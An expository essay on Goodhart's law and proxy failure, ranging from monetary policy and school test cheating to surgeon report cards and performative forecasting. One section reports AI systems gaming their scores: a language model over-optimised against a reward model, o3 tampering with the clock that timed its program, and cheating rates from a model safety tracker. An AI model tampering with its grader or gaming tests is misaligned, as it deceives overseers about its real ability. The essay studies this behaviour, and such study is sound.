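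A recovered world model also falls short of full causal understanding. It captures more than association because it covers the effects of the agent's own actions, but it doesn't necessarily show how those effects influence each other. For example, opening a vent might change both the temperature and the humidity of a room. An agent that knows how likely each combination is after each action can plan perfectly without knowing whether temperature affects humidity or the other way round. It would need to know which affects the other if someone installed a dehumidifier, because that changes the humidity directly.

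Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment, according to a later paper by Richens and colleagues. Combining the two results, Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with a new environment takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals in the same environment.

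These theorems make a strong case that general skill is evidence of understanding. Holding a house at 20°C takes almost no information about the house, but succeeding at a wide range of goals that take many steps requires information from which one could work out the effects of the available actions. That information may still be only a table of probabilities with no general law to explain them, rather like what the orbit-predicting network learned instead of Newton's law. Richens and colleagues also claim only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

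In practice, it is hard to show that an agent meets the conditions for its skill to count as evidence of understanding. The evidence comes from success on goals that combine many steps in new ways, and an observer who has watched the agent succeed at a hundred similar tasks knows little about how it would do on those goals.

### People who control what they cannot describe

Psychologists have compared how well people control a system with how well they answer questions about it. The best-known experiments use a simulated sugar factory, whose output participants try to control. *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (Berry and Broadbent, 1984) reports three experiments in which practice made people significantly better at controlling such systems but no better at answering written questions about them afterwards. Verbal instruction did improve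 their answers.

Some psychologists took results like these as evidence of two kinds of learning, conscious and unconscious. They were especially struck by studies in which the better controllers gave worse answers. Another explanation is that good controllers see less of the system.

Suppose a factory has 12 levels of output and 12 sizes of workforce, giving 144 combinations. Someone who reaches the target early and stays there will see only a few of these, while someone who keeps missing it will see many more. A questionnaire that covers all 144 will favour the worse controller. Two later experiments supported this explanation. Participants who controlled the system better had explored fewer of its transitions, and those who had explored more could answer more questions.

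If this is right, the good controllers' knowledge was narrow but not necessarily unconscious, because their effective control had removed the variation they needed to learn more, just as a good thermostat removes the variation an econometrician needs. A questionnaire about situations a participant has never met cannot show whether they lack the knowledge or are unable to put it into words. *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* (1997) raises further methodological difficulties in establishing whether what people learn from the sugar factory is explicit. Some direct evidence also counts against the idea that control is merely a habit. *Prediction, Explanation, and Control* cites an experiment by Hagmayer and colleagues in which people spontaneously learned causal relations while trying to control a system.

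*Prediction and Control in a Dynamic Environment* (Osman and Speekenbrink, 2012) compared people who learned by controlling an outcome with people who learned by predicting it. The controllers changed the values of some cues, while the predictors only watched the cues change. In the first study, with 60 participants, the predictors did as well as the controllers in tests of control after a short familiarisation period. In the second, with 28 participants, the controllers knew as much about the task as the predictors. Both groups could apply what they had learned to the other kind of test, though the controllers had an advantage overall.

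The editorial *Dynamics of decision-making* describes Osman and Speekenbrink's result as a one-way transfer, in which people who learned by controlling the system could also predict it, but those who learned by predicting could not control it. This is stronger than Osman and Speekenbrink's own summary and hard to reconcile with their first study. Their results give little support to the idea that people who learn by controlling gain a skill they can use only for control.

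Tikhonov and DeDeo (2023), in *Prediction, Explanation, and Control Under Free Exploration*, tested prediction, explanation and control on the same systems. Their 97 participants exchanged emojis with a simple chatbot that had four possible responses. Each response depended on the chatbot's previous one and on which of two emojis the participant sent. In the easy version, two of the eight combinations led to a random response, and in the hard version five did.

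The participants explored freely for 45 exchanges with the chatbot and then answered 20 two-option questions. One group had to predict the chatbot's next response, another to choose the message that would produce a given response, and a third to identify which earlier message had caused a given response. Half of the questions hid the chatbot's intermediate response. In their main scoring, Tikhonov and DeDeo counted an answer as right if it followed from what that participant had seen while exploring. Scoring by the chatbot's actual rules gave almost identical results.

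On the questions with nothing hidden, the order of the scores depended on the system:

| Task | Easy system | Hard system |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Control | Between the other two | 0.66 |
| Explanation | 0.58 | 0.55 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so on the hard system people could still control the chatbot fairly well even though they could no longer predict it. When the questions hid the intermediate response, scores on the three tasks did not differ significantly on either system.

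Tikhonov and DeDeo suggest that people answer the simpler questions with memorised rules of thumb for each task, and fall back on a general mental model when information is missing. The theorem about one-step agents fits this explanation. When nothing was hidden, participants answering the control question only had to judge which of two messages was more likely to work next, and a person can know that without knowing much else. When the intermediate response was hidden, they had to choose two messages in a row, and the advantage of control disappeared.

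The experiment was small for such a detailed comparison, with about 16 people for each combination of task and system. Exploring the chatbot also meant choosing messages, which may have been better practice for control than for prediction or explanation. Individual scores varied widely around the averages, with some people doing no better than chance and about a fifth scoring between 80% and 90% even on the hardest tasks. At least for this system, the ability to pick the right message is, on its own, weak evidence that someone can also explain the chatbot.

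### The illusion of control

People can also believe that they control something when they have no effect on it. Psychologists call this the illusion of control. They usually study it with an invented medicine, and measure its true effect by the difference

Δp = P(recovery | medicine) − P(recovery | no medicine)

If Δp is zero, the medicine does nothing. Suppose that three quarters of patients recover with or without it, and that a doctor gives it to three quarters of them. Out of 16 typical patients, the doctor sees:

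| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Given the medicine | 9 | 3 |
| Not given the medicine | 3 | 1 |

The recovery rate is 75% with or without the medicine. But in nine of the 16 cases the patient took the medicine and got better, and people tend to give such cases more weight than the others. Only four patients went untreated. A doctor who treated everyone would see 12 recoveries and have nothing to compare them with. If the doctor treated only half of the patients, six would take the medicine and get better, and there would be eight untreated patients for comparison.

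The illusion also depends on recovery being common. If only a quarter of patients recovered, the doctor who treats 12 of the 16 would see nine treated patients stay ill and three recover. A useless action can therefore seem effective when both the action and the good outcome are frequent. Someone who wants the outcome has reason to keep acting, and so will rarely find out what happens without the action.

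In *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions*, Barberia, Blanco and colleagues (2013) measured this effect in 60 secondary school students. Each student saw 40 fictitious patients, decided whether to give each one the medicine, and then rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. One medicine left the chance of recovery unchanged at 75%, while another raised it from 12.5% to 75%.

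Half of the students did this before a lesson on comparing what happens with and without a supposed cause, and the other half did it afterwards:

| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients given the useless medicine | 75% | 56% |
| Rating of the useless medicine | 62 | 31 |
| Rating of the effective medicine | 70 | 72 |

Without the lesson, the students rated the useless medicine almost as highly as the effective one. The lesson halved this illusion without making students more sceptical of the medicine that worked. According to a statistical analysis, part of the improvement came from treating fewer patients, and the rest from judging the evidence better.

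Acting often explains only part of the illusion of control. In *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control*, Orgaz, Estévez and Matute (2013) gave participants a similar task with 100 patients, 80% of whom recovered whatever the participant did. People who gave the medicine more often rated it more highly, with a correlation of 0.42. But the gamblers rated it at 71 on average and the comparison group at 57, although both groups gave it about equally often. The gamblers seem to have drawn stronger conclusions from similar evidence.

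People who falsely believe they control events might be unable to tell which events they caused, or they might be able to tell fairly well but claim credit when in doubt. For example, someone who says "I did it" after 90 of 100 events they caused, and after 30 of 100 they did not, is right 80% of the time but still claims credit too often. Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe (2024), in *When is a causal illusion an illusion?*, used signal detection theory to separate these two possibilities in an experiment with 371 students. The students clicked on a circle and then gained points, lost points or saw no change. Their click caused the event in half of the trials, and they had to say whether it had.

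By the second half of the session, the students were right about 80% of the time. They were also biased towards saying "I did it", most strongly after gaining points. The students who were better at the task had a stronger bias, which suggests that the illusion did not come only from an inability to tell the difference.

The experiment also partly supports the older explanation. In trials where the event did not depend on clicking, students who clicked more often were more often wrong about whether they had caused it, with correlations of about −0.65 between clicking and accuracy. Almost half of the students were less than 70% accurate in at least one kind of trial.

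People may therefore be better at recognising their own effects than the medicine experiments suggest, but the students had two advantages that a doctor lacks. When a click caused an event, the event followed at once, so the students had probably not caused an event that came without a recent click. They also learned after every answer whether they had been right. A doctor whose patient recovers a week after taking a medicine has neither advantage, and can learn whether the medicine helped only by comparing patients who took it with similar patients who did not.

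## Goodhart's law and the four ways a proxy fails

A doctor who judges a medicine by how many patients recover after taking it is using a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Similarly, school boards often judge teachers by their pupils' test scores, and patients often judge surgeons by how many people die in their care. A proxy can track the goal for years and then stop once someone starts to act on the proxy. Most people call this Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, although his own claim was narrower.

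### The money equation that broke down

Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968. According to his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997), the Bank asked him to find out whether one could predict the demand for money, meaning how much money people hold at given incomes, prices and interest rates. In 1970 he and Andrew Crockett reported that this relation was fairly stable for two measures of money, M1 and M3. M1 is mostly cash and current accounts, and M3 also includes deposits that pay interest.

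The Bank used this finding to argue against the direct limits on bank lending that governments had imposed more or less continuously since 1939. If people reliably hold less money when interest rates rise, the Bank can control the amount of money through interest rates alone. In 1971 it dropped the limits, and the large banks gave up the cartel they had used to fix their interest rates.

Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* tested the relation on later data. It fitted equations to figures from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and compared their forecasts with the next ten quarters. M3 grew faster than forecast in nine of them. In eight, the error was more than twice the equation's standard error, which should happen about once in 20 quarters. The equation for M1 had only two errors that large.

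Goodhart (2014) explains in *Competition and Credit Control* why the M3 equation failed. Under the cartel, the gap between the interest rates banks charged and paid had never changed, so nobody could estimate its effect and the equations left it out. After 1971 the banks competed by paying more for deposits while holding down the rates on loans. At times the gap became negative, and a company could profit by borrowing from one bank and depositing the money in another. These deposits increased M3 although nobody planned to spend more.

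Goodhart had warned colleagues in early 1971 that M3 would mislead them after the reform and recommended watching M1 instead. They kept M3, which was already the official measure.

Other countries had similar trouble, and the relation that broke down most badly was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen. Goodhart joked about this in a paper for a 1975 conference in Sydney, later reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). He wrote that under "Goodhart's Law", "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that appears to be his, calls this a throwaway line that rested on limited observation and lacked the deeper analysis of the Lucas critique.

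Part of the pattern may have been luck. Central banks tended to choose the measure with the most stable record, and the best record among several usually overstates the measure's stability somewhat. The chosen measure would therefore have done worse later even if nobody had acted on it. Luck explains less in Britain, where M1 and M3 had both looked stable and the change in banking rules was large.

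### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

The popular version of the law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about audits of British universities. She credited the idea to Keith Hoskin. Her version is about a single measure, whereas Goodhart's is about a relation between two quantities, such as M3 and national income. Readers usually take hers as a warning against setting targets.

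The psychologist Donald Campbell had made a related claim by the mid-1970s. Campbell's law is that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the stronger the pressure on others to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was supposed to monitor.

One of Campbell's examples shows both parts. Some American officials judged police departments by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and the researcher Jerome Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. The statistic became less accurate, and the courts gave lighter sentences to burglars who confessed to more crimes.

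Goodhart's law doesn't require this kind of corruption. The companies that borrowed money in order to deposit it were profiting from a gap in interest rates and had no reason to care what happened to M3.

Dan Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, argues that the popular version gets Goodhart wrong. A thermostat measures the temperature and also has it as a target, but the temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat is trying to control. The number of smallpox infections is likewise a good measure of a campaign to eliminate smallpox. Davies reads Goodhart as making a point about knowledge: policymakers get into trouble when they steer by a proxy for the hidden state of a complex system. He recommends targeting the thing one cares about, as central banks now do with inflation. (He gives the British measure as M0, a much narrower one, but Goodhart's own accounts say M3.)

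Davies is right about the history, and his argument is a good answer to people who oppose all targets. But the argument is harder to apply than it sounds, because officials often know the thing they care about only through someone's report. For example, a health minister sees reported smallpox infections, and local officials who expect punishment for each case have a reason to report fewer. Davies accepts that targeting the right thing doesn't prevent people from gaming the system, which he regards as a broader problem.

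The thermostat also shows that a relation can collapse without anything going wrong. Goodhart's sentence is literally true of the heated house, because good control removes the correlation between the weather and the indoor temperature.

### Regressional failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that acting on a proxy can break its relation to the goal. The paper uses "regulator" for anyone who chooses by the proxy. The regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a proxy M. In the simplest case, the regulator keeps every option with M above some threshold.

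Regressional failure happens because selecting for a high proxy also selects for whatever else makes the proxy high. Let M = G + noise, where the noise is independent of the goal and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero. The expected goal for an option with score m is then

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / [Var(G) + Var(noise)]

If the two variances are equal, the expected goal is half the score. An option that scores 4 has an expected goal of 2, and the other 2 points are luck.

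This effect can make a useless programme look successful. Campbell mentioned rumours that some American remedial programmes admitted only the children with the lowest scores on a first test. With equal variances, children who scored 4 points below average on the first test would, on average, score only 2 points below it on a second. The programme could claim a 2-point gain even if it taught them nothing.

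Manheim and Garrabrant point out that only an exact proxy avoids this effect. It is often harmless. An employer who hires the applicant with the highest score will, on average, get someone worse than the score suggests, but has still made the best choice if every score is equally noisy.

Picking the highest score can be the wrong choice when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose that true school quality has a variance of 1. A small school scores 4, but its average depends on a few pupils and has a noise variance of 3. A large school scores 3 with a noise variance of 0.5. The formula gives an expected quality of 4 × 1/4 = 1 for the small school and 3 × 1/1.5 = 2 for the large one, so a parent who picks the higher score gets the school with the lower expected quality.

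### Extremal failure

In extremal failure, the relation between proxy and goal holds in the observed range but not at the extremes that selection reaches. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases where the regulator's model was a simplification that worked only in the ordinary range from cases where the process itself changes beyond some point.

A breeder who uses a bird's weight as a proxy for its health could run into the first case. Let w be how much heavier a bird is than the lightest in the original flock, in hundreds of grams, and suppose that its health is w − 0.05w². In the original flock, w runs from 0 to 2 and health rises almost in a straight line from 0 to 1.8, so the breeder reasonably concludes that heavier birds are healthier. After many generations of breeding from the heaviest, w reaches 20. The straight line predicts a health of 18, but health peaks at w = 10 and falls back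 to 0 at w = 20.

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the second case with instruments that measure wind speed. If a gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, its readings in those winds no longer have their usual relation to storm damage. An engineer who had studied only ordinary winds would have no reason to expect this, however many readings they had taken.

### When selecting harder stops helping

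With normal noise, an employer who becomes more selective keeps getting better applicants on average. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) use the same model, M = G + noise, and study what happens as the regulator keeps a shrinking share of the options. They prove that the employer's continued improvement depends on how often the noise takes extreme values, which statisticians call the thickness of its tail.

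The table compares three versions of the model. The first has a normal goal and normal noise, each with a variance of 1. In the other two, the goal is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. One of these has exponential noise with a mean of 0.1. The other has power-law noise, which is always at least 0.1 and exceeds any larger value x with probability (0.1/x)^2.5.

| | Normal goal and noise | Bounded goal, exponential noise | Bounded goal, power-law noise |
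|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of proxy and goal, all options | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Expected goal, all options | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Expected goal, top 10% by proxy | 1.24 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Expected goal, top 1% | 1.89 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Expected goal, top 0.1% | 2.38 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Expected goal, top 0.01% | 2.80 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

Selecting harder always helps in the first column. In the second, it stops helping after the top 10%, and in the third it does harm. The proxy with the lowest overall correlation is the only one that remains useful at every level of selection.

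With power-law noise and a threshold of 5, the best options, with a goal of 1, need noise above 4 to pass, and the worst, with a goal of 0, need noise above 5. The worst options are therefore (4/5)^2.5, or 57%, as likely to pass as the best. As the threshold rises further, the two become almost equally likely to pass, and the expected goal falls back towards the average of 0.5. With exponential noise, the worst options are only about 0.005% as likely to pass as the best, and this ratio is the same at every high threshold, so the second column stays at 0.90.

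El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further selection is useless and strong when it is harmful. They suggest that, with thick-tailed noise, a regulator who knows the correlation ρ should keep at least a share √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options. This is about half of the options with a correlation of 0.9, and 14% with 0.99. Under this rule, keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is cautious. For the third column it gives a minimum of 52%, but stricter selection raises the expected goal until the regulator keeps only about the top 11%.

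If the goal can also take extreme values and has a thicker tail than the noise, a very high score probably comes from a very good option, and the proxy gets better as the regulator selects more strongly. But if the noise has a much thicker tail, a very high score is probably a fluke.

Those results assume that the noise is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption and sort the outcomes into four kinds:

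| Outcome | What happens as the regulator selects harder |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The proxy stays positively correlated with the goal among the selected options, and the expected goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | That correlation falls to zero, but the expected goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The expected goal falls to its minimum |

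When the goal and the noise are both normally distributed, selecting for higher proxy scores keeps finding better options. The proxy can still look worthless among the highest scorers, because its correlation with the goal there is close to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi proved that selecting for higher scores also keeps finding better options when the goal and the noise are correlated, as long as the goal varies more than the noise.

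"Strong" has a stricter meaning in the 2025 paper than in the 2024 one. In the third column of the first table, the expected goal falls back to its average, not its minimum, so this case counts as strong in the 2024 paper but weak in the 2025 one.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example in which the goal does fall to its minimum. The goal cannot be negative. Worse options tend to have larger noise, as would happen if the worst sellers bought the most fake reviews. For one tail thickness, with noise of at least 1, the expected goal among options scoring above 10 is about 1/100. With a thinner tail, it can be about 1/1,000. The thinner tail is worse here, the opposite of what happens when the noise is independent.

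These theorems are hard to use because regulators choose using a proxy precisely when they cannot observe the goal. To learn how thick the tail of the noise is, they would have to measure the goal directly in some extreme cases.

An overall correlation between a proxy and the goal is a poor guide to what happens when the proxy is maximized, as one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulations suggests. An algorithm recommends items to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen, and the developer's measure of satisfaction underestimates the drift. Across the candidate algorithms, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. Out of 100,000 candidates, the best achieved a true satisfaction of 56,539, while the one that scored highest on the measure achieved 986.

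### Causal failure

Regressional and extremal failures can occur when the regulator only picks among existing options. In causal failure, the regulator intervenes, and the intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. Pushing a barometer's needle to "fair" is an example. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three versions:

| What the regulator changes | Example | Effect on the goal |
|---|---|---|
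| The proxy itself | A teacher raises the grades in the register | None |
| Something between the goal and the proxy | A householder warms the air around the thermometer with a candle | Usually none |
| A shared cause of both | A teacher trains pupils in exam technique, which helps them in two different tests | It may improve, but the proxy becomes less informative |

The last version can improve results even as it weakens the proxy. Suppose each score on two tests is the sum of exam technique, with a variance of 3, and knowledge specific to that test, with a variance of 1. The correlation between the tests is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. Training in exam technique that helps the weakest pupils most might cut the variance of technique from 3 to 0.75. Pupils would do better on both tests, but the correlation would fall to 0.75/1.75, or 0.43, making the first test a worse guide to the second.

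The Bank of England may have tried a real case of changing the proxy itself. In late 1973 the prime minister wanted money to grow more slowly without a further rise in interest rates. Goodhart designed a scheme, the "corset", that penalised banks for taking in too many new interest-bearing deposits. The growth of M3 soon slowed. But Goodhart thought that much of the earlier growth had been artificial and had mattered little to the rest of the economy. If he was right, removing that artificial growth also had little effect on the economy.

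British monetarists, who believed that money growth drives inflation, disagreed. M3 had surged and fallen back before inflation did the same, they pointed out, so broad money still seemed to predict inflation. The equation linking M3 to incomes and interest rates had clearly failed, but M3 could still have been useful as a warning of inflation. Oil prices and wage indexation also pushed up inflation in those years, so this one episode cannot settle the disagreement.

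### Adversarial failure

In adversarial failure, someone with different goals exploits the regulator's choice of proxy. The regulator need not reward them for doing so. If a funding body tends to overrate long proposals, a lobbyist can make sure that the projects they favour have long proposals. Length was previously unrelated to the lobbyist's interests, but the two are now correlated among the projects that the body funds.

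Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "cobra effect" for cases where the regulator pays people according to the proxy. In a story they treat as doubtful, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The officials had assumed that the number of dead cobras depended on how many people hunted. Breeding could also increase the number, but nobody had done it before because they had no reason to.

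Campbell gives better documented cases. Soviet nail factories made large nails when planners set targets by weight and small ones when they set targets by number. In Texarkana, companies that taught struggling pupils were paid according to the pupils' test gains, and an outside evaluator found that they had taught the answers to questions on the final test. The companies replied that the contract defined success as a higher score on that test. Campbell thought that such tests can measure achievement well under ordinary teaching, but stop doing so when the score becomes the purpose of teaching.

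### Teachers who altered answers

Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt estimated how often teachers corrupt a test in this way. According to NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, they examined the Iowa Tests taken by third to seventh graders in Chicago's public schools for signs that teachers or administrators had altered the answer sheets.

Their method combined two kinds of evidence. The first was an unexpected rise and fall in a class's scores, since pupils who have learned something should keep most of the gain the next year. The second was suspicious patterns in the answers, such as the same run of answers on many pupils' sheets, which could result from a teacher filling them in. Either could happen by chance, but both together are much less likely.

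Jacob and Levitt's *Rotten Apples* estimates that serious cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year and responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. The Chicago Reporter published an earlier, lower estimate from the same research, of about 2% of classrooms between 1993 and 1999, or some 700 cases. Cheating increased when Chicago began putting low-scoring schools on probation.

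In a follow-up study, Chicago's schools retested some of the classes under supervision. The classes that Jacob and Levitt suspected lost much of their gains, while classes that had improved without suspicious answers kept nearly all of theirs. These results support the method and show that a large gain could still be a sign of good teaching.

According to the Chicago Reporter, cheating explained no more than a tenth of the rise in the city's test scores, but the rest was not necessarily due to learning. ASCD's *Better Tests Don't Guarantee Better Instruction* reports that gains on high-stakes tests do not seem to carry over to low-stakes tests. Teachers can raise scores without cheating by concentrating on what the test covers. Davies would blame the test, since teaching to it would be harmless if it covered everything the school wanted pupils to learn.

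### Surgeons who chose their patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and by surgeon, adjusted for how ill the patients were. But surgeons can see signs of risk that the adjustment leaves out, so they may be able to improve their rates by turning away the patients most likely to die.

Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 low-risk patients, of whom 2% die, and 50 high-risk patients, of whom 10% die. The surgeon's death rate is 4.7%, or 7 deaths among 150 patients. If the surgeon stops operating on the high-risk patients, that rate falls to 2%. But if 20% of high-risk patients die without surgery, deaths among the same 150 people rise from 7 to 12.

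In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues looked for this effect in the records of elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in states that published no report cards. To avoid being misled by surgeons' choice of patients, they followed everyone who had a heart attack, whether or not a surgeon operated. They measured how ill each patient was by how much hospital care the patient had needed in the previous year.

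After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were healthier than before, relative to those elsewhere. More patients had surgery, but the increase was among the less ill. Heart attack patients as a whole cost more to treat, and the sicker ones had worse outcomes. The report cards also improved the matching of sick patients with hospitals, but Dranove and colleagues concluded that the harm was greater, at least in the short run.

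The comparison cannot rule out every other difference between the states, but it is better evidence than the published death rates, which would improve whether surgeons became more skilful or more selective about their patients.

### AI systems that optimise their scores

Developers of language models often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. The rating is a proxy for what people want.

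In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when a language model is optimised too far against a proxy. Collecting human judgments at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, then optimised a language model against those smaller models. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' ratings kept rising, but the gold model's ratings rose at first and then fell.

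In one method, the language model wrote several answers and the reward model picked the best. The gold rating closely followed the formula d(a − bd), where d is how far the chosen answers had moved from the language model's usual ones, and a and b are positive constants. The rating peaked at d = a/(2b) and returned to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak. The experiment used language models that are now very old, and its gold reward model is only a proxy for human judgment.

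More recent systems also exploit the programs that grade them. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, for example by tampering with the clock that timed its program. It cheated in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at another set of tasks. The model could see the code that calculated its score in the research tasks but not in the others, which may explain much of the difference. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. In these tests, across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

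Once a model has tampered with the clock, nobody can tell from its score whether it can write a fast program.

### Are there really four variants?

Manheim and Garrabrant say that the variants often occur together, and some borders between them are not sharp. If a teacher alters grades, they count this as causal failure when the teacher is the regulator and as adversarial failure when the teacher works for the regulator, although the act and its effect on the grades are the same. They also say that other agents cause failures through the same mechanisms as the other three variants. "Adversarial" therefore describes who breaks the relation, unlike the other names, which describe how it breaks.

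Regressional and extremal failure also overlap in the theorems about tails. Power-law noise that is independent of the goal fits the definition of regressional failure exactly, but the proxy works well in the ordinary range and misleads at the extremes, as in extremal failure.

M3 could illustrate all four failures. Central banks may have chosen their measures partly because of track records that owed something to luck. The British equations were based on a period when the gap between interest rates never changed, and they failed outside it. The Bank ended that period by changing the rules while relying on the equation. Companies then exploited the gap, though they didn't mean to mislead anyone.

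A rival view is that one mistake lies behind every case. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, writing up a colleague's ideas, argues that all Goodhart problems come from misjudging the causal relations between an action, the goal and the measure. Someone who knew all the relevant facts about these relations could work out the best action, and no proxy would mislead them. He sorts the mistakes by what the person got wrong:

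| What the person misjudged | Example |
|---|---|
| Structure: which variables affect which | Expecting a storm to pass because someone moved the barometer's needle |
| Function: how strongly, and in what form | Treating the breeder's curve as a straight line |
| Randomness: how the unexplained part varies | Preparing for ordinary accidents when very severe ones are fairly common |

He counts adversarial failure as a case in which the relations have changed since the person learned them, because someone else has reacted.

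Manheim and Garrabrant seem to contradict this. They write that causal failure can occur without any uncertainty or misunderstanding. In their example, a company chooses sites for windmills using a model of wind speeds. Many windmills in one place slow the wind, so the relation the model relied on no longer holds, even if the company knew this would happen.

The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a failure. Manheim and Garrabrant mean a collapse in the relation between proxy and goal. Mateusz means a result that is worse than the person expected and that they would have avoided by acting differently. If a company allowed for the slower wind and built the right number of windmills, the relation still collapsed, but the company has nothing to regret. The same is true of the thermostat's owner.

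Mateusz's account fits causal and extremal failure well, but it fits regressional failure less well. He explains the noise as a direct effect of the person's action on the measure, but an employer who picks the applicant with the highest score has not caused that applicant's good luck. An employer who knows how noisy the scores are will also expect the applicant to do worse than the score suggests, and may have no better way to choose.

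Mateusz's claim is also close to being true by definition. A school board may know exactly how many teachers will cheat and still keep the test because every alternative is worse. By his definition this isn't a Goodhart failure, since the board expected the result and would make the same choice again. Yet the scores are less accurate than before, and some pupils miss out on help they would have received if the scores had been accurate.

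The four names remain useful because each kind of failure calls for a different precaution. An employer can guard against lucky scores by testing the best applicants again, and a breeder can stop at weights that someone has already studied. Neither precaution would help with a barometer, where the only good test is to move the needle and see whether the weather changes. When other people have a reason to exploit the measure, the regulator needs a check they cannot influence, such as Chicago's supervised retests.

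## Forecasting scores when the forecaster can influence the outcome

A forecaster's score is also a proxy. People who pay for forecasts want to know what will happen, and they reward good scores because scores are measurable. If forecasters cannot affect the events, a well-chosen score is hard to exploit, because they do best on average by publishing what they believe. This no longer holds once the forecast or the forecaster can change the outcome.

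### Why honesty stops paying

A scoring rule is strictly proper if every forecast other than the forecaster's true belief has a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. These results assume that the published forecast does not change the event's probability. John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*.

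For the event whose probability becomes g(f) = 0.2 + 0.5f after people hear the forecast f, the best-scoring forecast was 0, although the only self-consistent one was 0.4. Splitting the expected Brier penalty into two terms shows why:

(f − g(f))² + g(f)(1 − g(f))

The first term is the forecast's error, and the second is how unpredictable the event is. A forecaster without influence can reduce only the first. Here the forecast changes both:

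| Published forecast | Resulting probability | Error term | Unpredictability term | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

A small departure from the self-consistent forecast adds almost nothing to the error term, because the error is squared. The unpredictability term changes much faster, at a rate of g′(f)(1 − 2g(f)), where g′ is the slope of the response. This rate is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 in the example. Some small lie therefore improves the score unless the forecast has no influence at that point or the event's probability is exactly one half.

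In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved that no strictly proper rule avoids the problem. For each such rule, there are cases where only one forecast is self-consistent and a different one scores better. Under mild assumptions about how people's responses vary, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it gives some outcome zero probability. In the example, switching to the logarithmic score only makes the forecast less dishonest. The best-scoring forecast is then about 18%, and the event happens 29% of the time.

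They also proved that, with two outcomes and the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast is at most L/2 away from the probability it produces if the slope of the response never exceeds L. If L is below 1, the forecast is also at most L/(2(1 − L)) away from the self-consistent forecast. For L = 0.5, these limits are 0.25 and 0.5, and the distances in the example are 0.2 and 0.4. Forecasts can reach both limits when the response is 0.25 + 0.5f, where f is the forecast. Every forecast from 0 to 1 then has the same expected penalty, 0.25, so a forecaster who cares only about the score has no reason to publish the honest 50%.

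To estimate the typical size of the errors, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 randomly chosen responses to forecasts with five possible outcomes. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it produced averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of cases. Because the responses were invented, these figures are little evidence of how strongly real audiences react.

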